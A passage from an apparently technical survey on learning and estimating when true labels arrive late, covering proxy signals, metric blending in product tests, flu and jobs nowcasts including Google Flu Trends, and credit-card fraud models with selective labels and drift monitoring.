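Here K is the number of options, T the number of rounds, d the delay in rounds and S the number of possible signals. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and both rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The first rate also applies to a learner that receives no signals.

For the lender, K is 4, S is 3 and d is 100. Over 10,000 customers, the first rate gives √(104 × 10,000), or about 1,020. The second gives √(7 × 10,000), or about 265, roughly a quarter as much. Both figures are only orders of magnitude. The second also leaves out a start-up term of about d√S, or 170 here, which becomes negligible only over a longer run.

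To get this benefit, the learner first collects about d late losses for each signal and averages them. After that, when a customer misses the first instalment, the learner immediately uses the average loss for missed instalments, minus a margin for sampling error. With three signals and a delay of 100, it has to wait for the real outcome in at most about 600 of the 10,000 rounds.

This is also why S appears in the formula. The learner has to estimate a separate average for each signal, so a very detailed signal takes longer to learn. If the lender recorded 150 kinds of first payment, min{S, d} would be 100, and the guarantee would be no better than for a learner that ignored the signal. In simulations with a delay of 100, Esposito and colleagues found that their method's advantage over a learner that ignored the signals shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12.

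If the link between signal and loss changes, the averages become misleading. Missed instalments might have meant default last year, but this year they mostly come from a fault in the payment system. The lender keeps acting on last year's average for the d rounds it takes new outcomes to come in, and an adversary could change the link again by then.

Changes in how the options produce signals are much less of a problem. If one plan suddenly leads to more missed instalments, the lender sees it immediately. Esposito and colleagues show that both rates hold even when these changes are adversarial. This matches Solozobov's point that changes in the inputs are visible before any labels arrive.

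The model assumes that a plan affects the loss only through the signal. A plan with a tiny first instalment would break that assumption, because nearly everyone would pay that instalment on time and some would still default later.

### Blending a proxy with a noisy truth

A true measure can also arrive on time but be too noisy to rely on. Online companies test product changes by showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. They may care about whether people keep subscribing, but a single change usually affects that so little that only a huge test could detect it. The effect on clicks is larger, though clicks are less important to the company.

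Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a rule for combining the two. The company averages the measured effect on the proxy and the measured effect on the true metric, and adopts the change if the average is significantly above zero. The weights that give the largest expected improvement in the true metric are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects on the two metrics varied and moved together across past tests, and Γ is the part of Σ that relates each metric to the true metric. Ω is the noise in the measurements of individual users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for significance. As n grows, the noise term disappears and all the weight moves to the true metric.

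In Chou's main simulation, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8. Putting the simulation's settings into the formula gives these weights:

| Users per group | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the true metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

A better proxy gets more weight: with 5,000 users per group, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the proxy's weight from 37% to 9%. The weights understate the proxy's influence, because effects on the proxy in this simulation are typically ten times as large as effects on the true metric. At 20,000 users, a proxy with a weight of 11% still moves the average about as much as the true metric does.

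Chou ran 1,000 simulations of a 100-test programme. Blending the two metrics gave larger total gains than using either alone at every size from 1,000 to 20,000 users. This was also true when a few changes had unusually large effects.

The simulation also shows a danger in relying on the proxy alone. When a change has no effect on the true metric, a rule based on that metric wrongly adopts it 5% of the time, as intended. A rule based on the proxy makes this mistake much more often, especially in larger tests. At a correlation of 0.8, the settings imply an error rate of about 28% with 1,000 users per group and about 45% with 20,000. Larger tests measure the effect on clicks more precisely, so they detect more of the changes that increase clicks without improving the true metric. The blend's error rate is between those of the two rules and falls as tests grow.

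Chou estimated the weights from 15 tests at Netflix, using clicks as the proxy for plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users it used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. The blend again had the highest estimated gains, but these come from the fitted model, not from decisions Netflix made with it.

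In this setting the measure of the truth is noisy but not late, unlike the 63-day results that Netflix compared with 14-day ones. The same logic should still apply to late labels. An overseer with ten confirmed outcomes has a very noisy measure of the truth, so they should rely mostly on the predictions at first and shift towards the outcomes as more arrive.

### What has to stay the same

All of these methods use past cases to estimate how the fast signal relates to the truth, then apply that estimate to new cases. When checks are slow, the labelled cases are necessarily older. Suppose the insurer's 200 investigated claims date from spring and the 10,000 unlabelled ones from autumn. Whether the spring labels can correct the autumn predictions depends on what has changed since spring.

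Perhaps fraud has simply become more common, rising from 10% to 14%, while fraudsters behave as before. The model still misses 20% of frauds and still flags 5.6% of honest claims, so it now flags 16% of all claims. Subtracting the old error of 3 points gives 13%, which is a little low, because the average error itself depends on how common fraud is. The weighted estimate is further off, at 11.8%, because it leans on the spring labels. But the insurer can recover the right answer from the two error rates:

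(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.16 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.056) = 0.14

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of this correction to count plankton in images from an underwater camera. They used about 420,000 labelled images from 2013 to correct a model's predictions for about 330,000 images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of what the camera captured. The corrected interval contained the hand-labelled count for 2014, which the uncorrected predictions missed. Year-old labels were good enough here because the model's error rates on plankton and on other matter had stayed about the same.

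The mix of claims might change instead. For example, more claims might come from young drivers, while a young driver's claim is as likely to be fraudulent as before. If the insurer knows how much the mix has changed, the original method can correct for this by giving more weight to the young drivers in the labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing estimators don't handle such changes in a general, well-founded way, and proposes estimators that do.

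Neither correction works if fraudsters learn to write claims that the model passes. Fraud could then rise to 14% while the model still flags 12% of claims. The insurer would subtract 3 points as before and report 9%, plus or minus 3.7 points, a range that excludes the true rate. The uncorrected 12% would have been closer. More labels from spring would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure, because the margin covers only sampling error and is valid only if the model still errs as it did then.

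The other results depend on the same condition. Immediate signals help the lender only as long as a missed instalment means what it did before. Chou's weights assume that future tests resemble past ones. An AI judge's bias can change with each new model it scores, because it may overrate one model and underrate the next. Dorner and colleagues therefore estimate the bias separately for every model, and labels for last year's model can't simply be reused to correct the scores of this year's model.

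Only recent labels give real protection against a shift in the model's average error. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that the basic form of *Prediction-powered inference* requires them anyway, because it measures the bias on labelled cases from the population of interest. There don't have to be many. If the spread of the model's errors stays about the same, 50 labels from autumn give the insurer a better estimate than 200 from spring once the average error has moved by more than about 3.2 points, and a better estimate than any number from spring once it has moved by more than 3.7 points. An insurer can get these labels by moving 50 random new claims to the front of the investigators' queue, but a lender can't speed up the outcomes of five-year loans.

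## Backtests of nowcasts in public health and economics

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present made before the official figure exists. It is a fast prediction about a total, such as this week's flu cases, rather than about a single payment or claim. Flu rates and job counts are useful for testing how such predictions work together with late official figures, because agencies keep publishing new figures and archives preserve the first version of many of them. In a backtest, researchers estimate the total for each past week using only the figures available then, and score the estimates against the agency's final figures.

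### First figures and final figures

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. Six days after each week ends, it publishes the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Some providers report late, so the CDC keeps revising that share for weeks. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that most earlier tests of flu nowcasts used the final revised figures, which nobody had at the time.

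Using revised data instead of the figures first published can change a backtest's result considerably. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014) estimated each week's flu rate from the official figures for the previous three weeks. The average error was 42% higher with first-published figures than with revised ones. Adding a measure of how many people were tweeting about having flu reduced the error by 29.6% with first-published figures, but by only 6.09% with revised ones. A backtest on revised data would therefore have made the tweets look much less useful than they were, because the revised figures were more accurate than those available at the time.

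The same study shows how accuracy changes with lead time. The errors here are in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Timing of the estimate | Official figures only | With tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks ahead | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Four weeks ahead | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| One week ahead | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Same week (nowcast) | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| First official figure | 0.14 | |
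| Official figure five weeks later | 0.05 | |

A health department with only official data can roughly halve its error by waiting about a week for the first official figure. If it also has the tweets, waiting reduces the error much less. The test was not a complete replay, because Paul and colleagues had only three flu seasons and fitted the model for each season on the other two, even when those came later.

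### Google Flu Trends

Google launched the best-known flu nowcast in 2008. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues) describes how it worked. Google's engineers looked through about 50 million search terms for those whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's flu figures. They added up those terms' share of all searches, then used a linear formula fitted to past data to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The estimates came out up to two weeks before the CDC's reports, and the engineers hoped health officials would use them to decide matters such as how to stock and distribute vaccine.

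*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google Flu Trends failed twice when it mattered most. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google then rebuilt the model. In the winter of 2012–13, the rebuilt model greatly overestimated flu and put the peak three weeks late. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Copeland and colleagues wrote that the start and peak of a season mattered more to them than the number of cases, but the late peak meant that the model failed by that standard too.

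The overestimates had begun well before that winter. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. When the models were tested on data not used to fit them, the search model had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model using only older official figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and combining the two models reduced the error to 0.232.

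The combined model did best because it used both the official figures, which showed how much flu there had been two weeks earlier, and the searches, which gave some idea of what had changed since. It also used the search model's latest known errors, which were informative because they persisted. If the search model's estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next.

The figures that Copeland and colleagues published for January 2013 show how much even a crude correction could have done. The fourth column below subtracts the search model's error from two weeks before, and the last simply reuses the official figure from two weeks before:

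| Week starting | Search model | CDC figure | Search model, corrected | Old CDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 10.11% | 4.33% | 8.28% | 6.07% |
| 13 January | 10.56% | 4.52% | 6.59% | 4.65% |
| 20 January | 9.41% | 4.22% | 3.63% | 4.33% |

By the third week, the correction had reduced the error from 5.2 points to 0.6. The old official figure had an even smaller error because flu levels were barely changing by then. A regression that combines all these signals can determine how much weight to give each one, as the weighted estimate did for the insurer.

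Google received official flu figures every week, but these slow checks, which would have revealed the drift in its estimates, had no effect on them. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that the model used CDC data only in its initial training and then ran through the season without it. The engineers evaluated the model after every season, but they kept the 2009 version because it had performed well in the following years.

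#### Google's explanation and the reply

Copeland and colleagues suggested that the error arose because heavy news coverage of flu had led worried people to search for it whether or not they were ill. The system had a detector that removed sudden jumps in searches, but the engineers had designed it for news stories that last three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searches lasted all season, so the detector did not remove them. Google responded by reducing the influence of flu searches when media coverage was high and adopting a different statistical method for weighting the search terms.

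In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues replied that this explanation was weak. News coverage had probably been at least as heavy during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the model did relatively well. Google's chart of news coverage seemed to start in 2010, after both episodes. The model's estimate was also about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the famous failure. That error drew less attention because there was less flu at the time, which made the error smaller in percentage points.

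Lazer and colleagues thought that Google's changes to its own search engine were at least partly responsible for the model's errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely followed the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders could not test the explanation properly because Google kept its list of search terms secret.

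Reducing the influence of searches during heavy news coverage helps only if the news caused the errors, which is disputed. Lazer and colleagues also warned that doing so could hide a real epidemic that was in the news. Subtracting the latest known error helps whatever the cause, as long as the error lasts longer than it takes for the official figures to arrive.

Google's revised model did better in 2013–14, with a mean absolute error of 0.211, against 0.233 for older official figures, but it still put the peak about 30% too high. Adding official figures and past errors reduced the error to 0.085. With only 30 weeks of national data, that improvement could have been due to chance, but the combined model was also significantly better across the ten US regions.

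#### Was the search model useful?

On its own, Google Flu Trends was less accurate than simply assuming that this week's flu rate equals last week's official figure. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods from 2007 to 2015 and found an average error of 0.38 points for Google Flu Trends and 0.20 for the simple rule. With first-published figures, the gap was smaller, at 0.42 against 0.27.

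Kandula and Shaman argue that critics were still too harsh, because earlier studies judged the search model without allowing for errors in the first official figures. But even with 2012–13 left out, the model's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, though those figures come out later. They make a stronger case for combining the two sources. Correcting each new search estimate with the previous three weeks of official and search data reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar benefit from a model that kept updating the relationship between searches and flu. Adding the search data reduced that model's error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data it used.

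Paul and colleagues got a less favourable result. Adding Google's estimates to first-published official figures left the error unchanged in 2011–12, raised it from 0.30 to 0.45 in 2012–13 and lowered it slightly in 2013–14. The likely reason is that their formula gave Google's estimate a fixed weight, learned from other seasons, regardless of its recent errors, so those errors carried over into the combined estimate.

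In 2014–15, Google began using official data during the flu season. Kandula and Shaman found that this last version was not markedly better than the earlier ones, so adding slow figures does not guarantee a good result. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop running the website and give the data to research institutions.

### Completing a partial count

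Many health agencies now base their nowcasts on the early part of the official count. Suppose laboratories have reported 4 cases from yesterday's samples, and they usually report 40% of cases by this stage. The expected total is 4 / 0.40 = 10. Insurers already use this idea to estimate claims that have not yet come in. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) built free software around it, described in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*.

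Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared several nowcasting methods on norovirus, a stomach bug, in England in the winter of 2023–24 in *An application of nowcasting methods*. About 20% of each week's cases entered the national database only after the week had ended. They adjusted the models' settings on four weeks of data from October, then refitted the models each week until March. Each Sunday, the models estimated the final count for each of the previous seven days. The researchers scored these estimates against all cases reported within 50 days, using the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide ranges and missing the true value, so lower is better.

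| Method | Average daily error (cases) | Daily interval score | Average weekly error (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's reported counts | 7.73 | 7.73 | 29.74 |
| Forecast from the past trend | 7.18 | 4.57 | 34.04 |
| The same type of forecast, plus online symptom reports | 15.36 | 10.28 | 100.35 |
| Detailed model of trend and reporting delay | 4.07 | 3.03 | 22.35 |
| Simpler, more flexible model of trend and delay | 3.39 | 2.29 | 16.00 |
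| Average of the three best models | 3.80 | 2.64 | 19.35 |

The two models that used the partial reports did best, and the simpler one beat the more detailed one. Adding a separate fast signal, the symptoms people entered on the health service's advice website, more than doubled the daily error. Mellor and colleagues suggest that the symptoms may have been too general, since other winter illnesses also cause them, or may not have appeared before the confirmed cases. The version with symptoms also used 150 days of past data instead of 60, which may have contributed to the larger error.

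Partial counts can mislead when the reporting delay changes. In the week ending 14 January 2024, unusually few case reports arrived on time, and both models that relied on partial reports underestimated the total. The forecast from the past trend did not use those reports and was unaffected. Averaging the three models reduced the error.

Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem in German data on COVID-19 hospital admissions. Reports for children under five arrived after 3.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for adults aged 35 to 59. When the researchers applied the national delay to the young children, the model overestimated how many cases were still to be reported, and its error score more than doubled. They also found a programming error in an earlier method that other researchers had used as a benchmark. Fixing it improved the national score by about 12%, so some newer methods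 may have looked better than they should have when compared with the faulty version.

A live test is stricter than a backtest because nobody can adjust a model after seeing the outcome. In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) collected weekly estimates of how common each COVID-19 variant was in each state from October 2024 to June 2025. They scored the estimates against the samples that laboratories had reported 90 days later. Most of the five models performed roughly the same as or slightly worse than a simple baseline that pooled data from the whole country. Models built for a single location did better than those covering every state, possibly because their developers had more local data and got it sooner.

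The correct labels also changed during the test. In April 2025, scientists split one group of variants in two, so a sample with one label in March could have another in May. MacArthur and colleagues therefore labelled the late samples with the naming system in use on the date of each estimate, to avoid penalising teams for failing to predict a change of names.

### Growth and jobs

Economic statistics go through similar stages. A *flash estimate* of gross domestic product (GDP) is an early figure that a statistical office calculates before all its sources are complete. The office revises it as fuller surveys and tax records arrive. Forecasters produce nowcasts even earlier, using monthly data such as retail sales, factory output and employment, and update them whenever a new figure comes out. A nowcast made in the first month of a quarter covers two months that haven't happened yet, so readers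 need to know when a nowcast was made to interpret its accuracy.

A nowcast's measured error also depends on which official figure it is meant to match. Suppose a model estimates growth of 0.6%, the flash estimate is 0.4% and the figure after several years of revisions is 0.1%. The nowcast was off by 0.2 percentage points from the flash estimate and by 0.5 from the revised figure. An investor betting on the market's reaction to the flash estimate cares about the first error, but a finance ministry planning its tax revenue cares about the second.

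American job figures show how large revisions can be, and how hard they are to predict. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) explains that the monthly survey covers almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies. It can miss job losses at firms that closed and didn't answer, and job gains at firms too new to be in the sample. The annual comparison with tax records lowered the job count by 598,000 for March 2024 and by 898,000 for March 2025 (the seasonally adjusted version of the 862,000 mentioned earlier). The preliminary revision for March 2026 lowers it by only 79,000.

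The Bureau of Labor Statistics spreads each revision fairly smoothly over the preceding year, according to Berger (*The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, 2026). The revision of 898,000 jobs therefore means the survey had overstated job growth by about 75,000 a month. The preliminary estimate of the overstatement for the following year was less than 7,000 a month.

Correcting for past errors, which would have helped Google Flu Trends, would have failed here. Subtracting the previous year's error from the survey would have removed two-thirds of the error for March 2025, but for March 2026 it would have turned an overestimate of 79,000 into an underestimate of about 819,000. Flu errors lasted for months and could be measured against the CDC's figures within a week or two, whereas the job survey's error had mostly disappeared by the time anyone could measure it. The day before the 2026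 revision came out, Berger wrote that it was more likely to be upward than downward.

A small total revision can also hide larger errors in individual industries. The 2026 revision lowered employment in manufacturing and retail but raised it in construction, so anyone using the survey to judge whether factories were hiring had more reason for caution than the total suggests. Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects a smaller overall reduction in the final figures, which are due in February 2027.

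### Acting on an early figure

The risk of waiting for official figures depends mainly on how quickly conditions are changing. In mid-January 2013, the two-week-old CDC figure was off by 0.13 points, while Google's estimate was off by 6 points. A health department that relied on Google might have prepared for twice as many patients as came. But if cases were doubling every week, a two-week-old figure would show only a quarter of the current level. England's official norovirus reports leave out the most recent week because its data are incomplete, so a hospital that uses only those reports could miss the start of a surge.

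For jobs, the delay is much longer. In late August 2026, just before the revision, the survey covered employment up to July, but the tax records stopped at December 2025. A central bank that waited for the tax records would have been setting interest rates on information about eight months old. If it had trusted the survey in the year to March 2025, it would have thought the job market was stronger than it was, and might have kept rates too high. Lowering them later would not restore the jobs that firms had cut in the meantime.

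Backtests cannot measure these costs, and acting on a nowcast can change the figures used to score it. If a nowcast warns of a bad flu season and officials respond with a successful vaccination campaign, fewer people fall ill and the warning looks like a false alarm. Publishing details of a nowcast can also distort its estimates. When Google Flu Trends launched, the New York Times printed one of the model's search terms, and Copeland and colleagues saw searches for it rise immediately. They kept the other terms secret to protect the estimates, which also made it harder for outsiders to work out what was going wrong.

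The official figures are also an imperfect standard. The CDC's flu rate counts only people who were ill enough to see a doctor, and Kandula and Shaman note that nobody knows how the severity of an illness affects whether someone searches for it online. A search model could therefore detect a real wave of mild illness and still score badly, because most of those people would not have seen a doctor.

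## Learning from fraud data while the true labels are late

In card fraud, the bank's predictions determine which payments investigators check, and a payment that the bank refuses never gets a label. The last model's predictions therefore affect which labels the bank has for training the next one. Flu nowcasts don't have this problem because they don't affect which cases the CDC counts.

### From the terminal to the investigator

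Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a fraud system with five layers of control, modelled on the one their industrial partner ran. The first is the payment terminal, which takes a few milliseconds to check the PIN, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. The second is a set of blocking rules, which have to be just as fast, so they use only the details of the payment, not the cardholder's history.

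A payment that passes both layers goes through before the system compares it with the cardholder's usual spending, recent purchases and last known location. Investigators write scoring rules for patterns they already know. For example, a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent might get a fraud score of 0.95. A statistical model trained on past labels looks for patterns the rules don't cover. Finally, investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, block any card with a confirmed fraud and review its other recent payments.

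In this design, the model scores a payment too late to stop it, but can prevent the next fraud on the same card. *How we built it* describes a system at the payment company Stripe that can prevent the first loss too, because it scores each payment in under 100 milliseconds, before confirming it. The system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments.

### Quick verdicts and late labels

The bank in this design gets labels in two streams. Investigators' verdicts arrive the same day but cover only the few cards the system flagged. Labels for the other payments arrive later, through disputes or by default.

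Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to learn from the two streams by replaying more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. Each day, the model ranked the payments, and simulated investigators checked the 100 most suspicious cards. Labels for all of that day's payments arrived seven days later. Every model was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees.

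| Model | Share of checked cards that were fraudulent, 2014–15 | Same, 2013 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Quick verdicts alone | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Idealised model given every label at once | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Both streams pooled in one model | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Late labels alone | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

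In 2014–15, the averaged pair found 12 more fraudulent cards a day than the pooled model, with the same number of phone calls and training data from the same period. The daily figures varied a lot, mainly because the number of fraudulent cards did, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

The table also shows roughly how much a week's delay in labels reduces detection. The idealised model and the late-label model each learned from about a week of complete labels, but the late-label model used labels that were a week older. It found 5 fewer fraudulent cards per 100 checked than the idealised model in 2014–15, and 4 fewer in 2013.

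#### Why pooling wastes the verdicts

Pooling the verdicts with the late labels gives the verdicts little influence, because the late labels far outnumber them. At about 185,000 payments a day, eight days of late labels cover nearly 1.5 million payments, while a week of verdicts covers the payments on only 700 cards.

The training method probably makes this worse. Each tree is trained on all the frauds and about as many genuine payments, chosen at random, so that the genuine payments don't outweigh the frauds. In the pooled model, that sample includes only about one in 400 genuine payments, so few trees are trained on any particular false alarm that investigators have just cleared. When a model is trained only on verdicts, frauds make up a much larger share of the data, so each tree is trained on many more of the cleared alerts.

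Those cleared alerts are valuable because they resemble the cases investigators will see next. A model trained on the investigators' verdicts learns to tell fraud from an honest customer's unusual shopping trip, while one trained on the late labels mostly learns to tell fraud from routine purchases like groceries. When the bank averages the two models, a payment reaches the top of the list only if both give it a very high score. Equal weights worked about as well as any, and even choosing the best weight each day with hindsight barely improved the results.

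The last column of the table measures how often a model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Most of those comparisons involve ordinary payments that investigators would never look at. The verdict model was trained on few of these payments and does worst, while the idealised model was trained on over a million and does best. Fraud researchers often use this measure, but the averaged pair and the late-label model both score 0.94 on it, even though the pair finds about 50% more fraudulent cards.

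#### Longer delays and sudden changes

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also doubled the latency to 15 days and let the models learn from 30 days of verdicts instead of 15. In 2014–15, the averaged pair still found 38 fraudulent cards per 100 checked, so the extra verdicts made up for the longer wait. The late-label model found 24, and a model that learned once and was never updated found 23. Retraining every day on late labels alone therefore found only one more fraudulent card per 100 checked than never updating, though in the 2013 data it found four more.

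In another test, they joined payments from non-consecutive months to create a sudden change. The late-label model's precision fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second, and the averaged pair's by 7.7%. The verdicts helped the pair adapt to the change, but not completely.

### Learning mainly where the system was already suspicious

A delay alone makes an estimate out of date, but Prati and de Faria point out that the estimate becomes biased when the chance of seeing a label depends on the model's decision or on the label itself. This is called the *selective-labels problem*. Investigators' verdicts have this bias because investigators check only the payments the model flags. Late labels are less biased, but they never cover refused payments.

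*Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of business tasks for testing AI agents, shows how misleading such records can be. One task is to find couriers who steal the orders they deliver. In the first half of the year, an automatic risk system warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also thieves. The deactivations were almost always right, but they covered only 44% of the thieves among the warned couriers. An agent running GPT-6 Astra used the deactivations, together with thefts that staff had confirmed, as its labels. Its model scored 0.932 on the same kind of ranking measure, but that score was measured against those same labels. The instructions had recommended using them, so the result is better evidence about the labels than about the agent's judgment.

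More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims it thinks most likely to be fraudulent. It could investigate indefinitely without learning the true pattern of fraud, because it kept checking the same sort of claim. An insurer that chose claims at random, with probability proportional to how suspicious they looked, did learn the pattern. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they only conjecture the general conditions under which a strategy works.

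Banks may find even that much randomness hard to introduce, because each call about a payment that is probably genuine leaves less time for calls about payments that are probably fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues write in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that investigators would not accept having to check many uninteresting payments.

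#### A correction that failed

Statisticians often correct a selective sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that it under-represents. The weight for each labelled payment is

(overall chance that a payment gets checked) / (chance that a payment like this one gets checked)

When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this reweighting to the model trained on verdicts, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 0.32 to 0.26 in the 2014–15 data. They explain that payments more likely to be fraudulent are also more likely to be checked, so the formula gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The ranking of ordinary payments also got slightly worse, falling from 0.87 to 0.85. Some of the decline may have occurred because the reweighted model used a different type of random forest.

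The same correction did help when the researchers selected payments at random from those over €500. That selection depended only on the amount, which the model could see, and not on whether the payment was fraudulent. Reweighting can work for some kinds of selection, but it cannot supply the outcomes of payments the bank blocked.

### Letting a few suspicious payments through

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud models, Manapat describes training a replacement for a model that had been blocking payments for a year. The new model was trained with the same method but performed much worse. Manapat doubts that changes in the thieves' behaviour could explain such a large drop. The old model had blocked the payments it rated most suspicious, so their outcomes were missing from the new model's training data.

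The remedy is to let a small random share of the suspicious payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, a company scores a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 suspicious ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds turn up among the 900,000 payments below the cutoff. The model therefore misses 10,000 of about 90,000 frauds, or about 11%. When the company trains the next model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20, so that they also represent the ones it blocked.

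To get this information, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. If it let through only 0.1% of the suspicious payments, it would accept about 80 frauds. But its estimate that 80% of the suspicious payments are fraudulent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, instead of about 1.

The company can learn more for the same cost by letting through more payments near the cutoff, where it is least certain, and perhaps one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. It can then weight each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through, and use the same records to estimate what a different cutoff or a new model would have done. Manapat suggests treating the cost as a budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud accepted on purpose.

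Payments with a very small chance of getting through made Stripe's estimates unstable. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day period Stripe was measuring. A thief may also try the same card ten times in a row. Because those attempts are not independent, the company has to let the whole session through or block all of it.

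Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe a similar approach from their work at the travel company Booking.com. Online businesses commonly approve a fixed percentage of transactions whatever their score, which gives an unbiased sample but leads to high fraud losses. To reduce these losses, Tax and colleagues suggest approving transactions where the expected loss is low or the model is especially uncertain.

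### Drift that is invisible without labels

Even a perfectly random sample gets its labels late, so a bank also needs some way to notice drift during the blind period. Solozobov tested monitors that use no labels on 590,540 online payments from a public dataset covering 182 days. A simple fraud model learned from the first 30 days. For each of the next five 30-day windows, the monitors compared the payments' features, the model's scores and its confidence with those from the first window. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways:

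| Change | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Random noise and altered labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels only | 0 of 5 |

The perfect scores came from an easy test. The noise pushed the usual measure of feature drift to more than 50 times its alarm level. The test also counted a change as detected if the monitors' combined reading differed enough from their reading on the unaltered data. A real bank has no unaltered copy of the same month to compare with, and must decide whether a shift is harmful or just reflects the holiday season.

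The zero was certain from the start because the monitors do not use labels. Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the frauds as genuine but left the payments themselves unchanged, so the monitors' readings had to stay the same. The relabelling also cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2% by the last window, whereas a new scheme that evades the model would normally raise fraud. The experiment therefore illustrates a logical limit but does not measure how often real fraud changes in this way.

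In a separate calculation, Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scored the quality of the bank's evidence from 0 to 1. Without drift, the score falls to 0.42 after 60 days and 0.04 after 180. If the meaning of the inputs changes, it falls to 0.24 after 60 days. These figures depend on decay rates built into the simulation, so a bank cannot use them to decide how often to check.

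#### Why better monitors would not help

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) gives a short proof that the limit applies to every method. Everything a bank knows today, including its payments, its scores and the labels that have arrived, is consistent with two possible worlds. In one, every recently approved payment that still lacks a label is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. Any method will give the same answer in both worlds because it has the same data, so it cannot guarantee in both that the risk is low.

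The second world is absurd, but a bank can rule it out only by assuming something about how fraud changes, and it cannot confirm that assumption from the unlabelled payments. For instance, it might assume that new frauds will always look unusual, which would let the monitors detect them.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found a similar blind spot in label-free monitors, using simulated changes to mental-health data. The monitors occasionally raised alarms, but they did so even before the drift began, and the alarms did not follow its size. A detector that used labels raised an alarm soon after the model began to deteriorate if the labels arrived immediately. When the labels were delayed by the months or years that real mental-health outcomes can take, the detector never raised an alarm for the deterioration within the simulated period.

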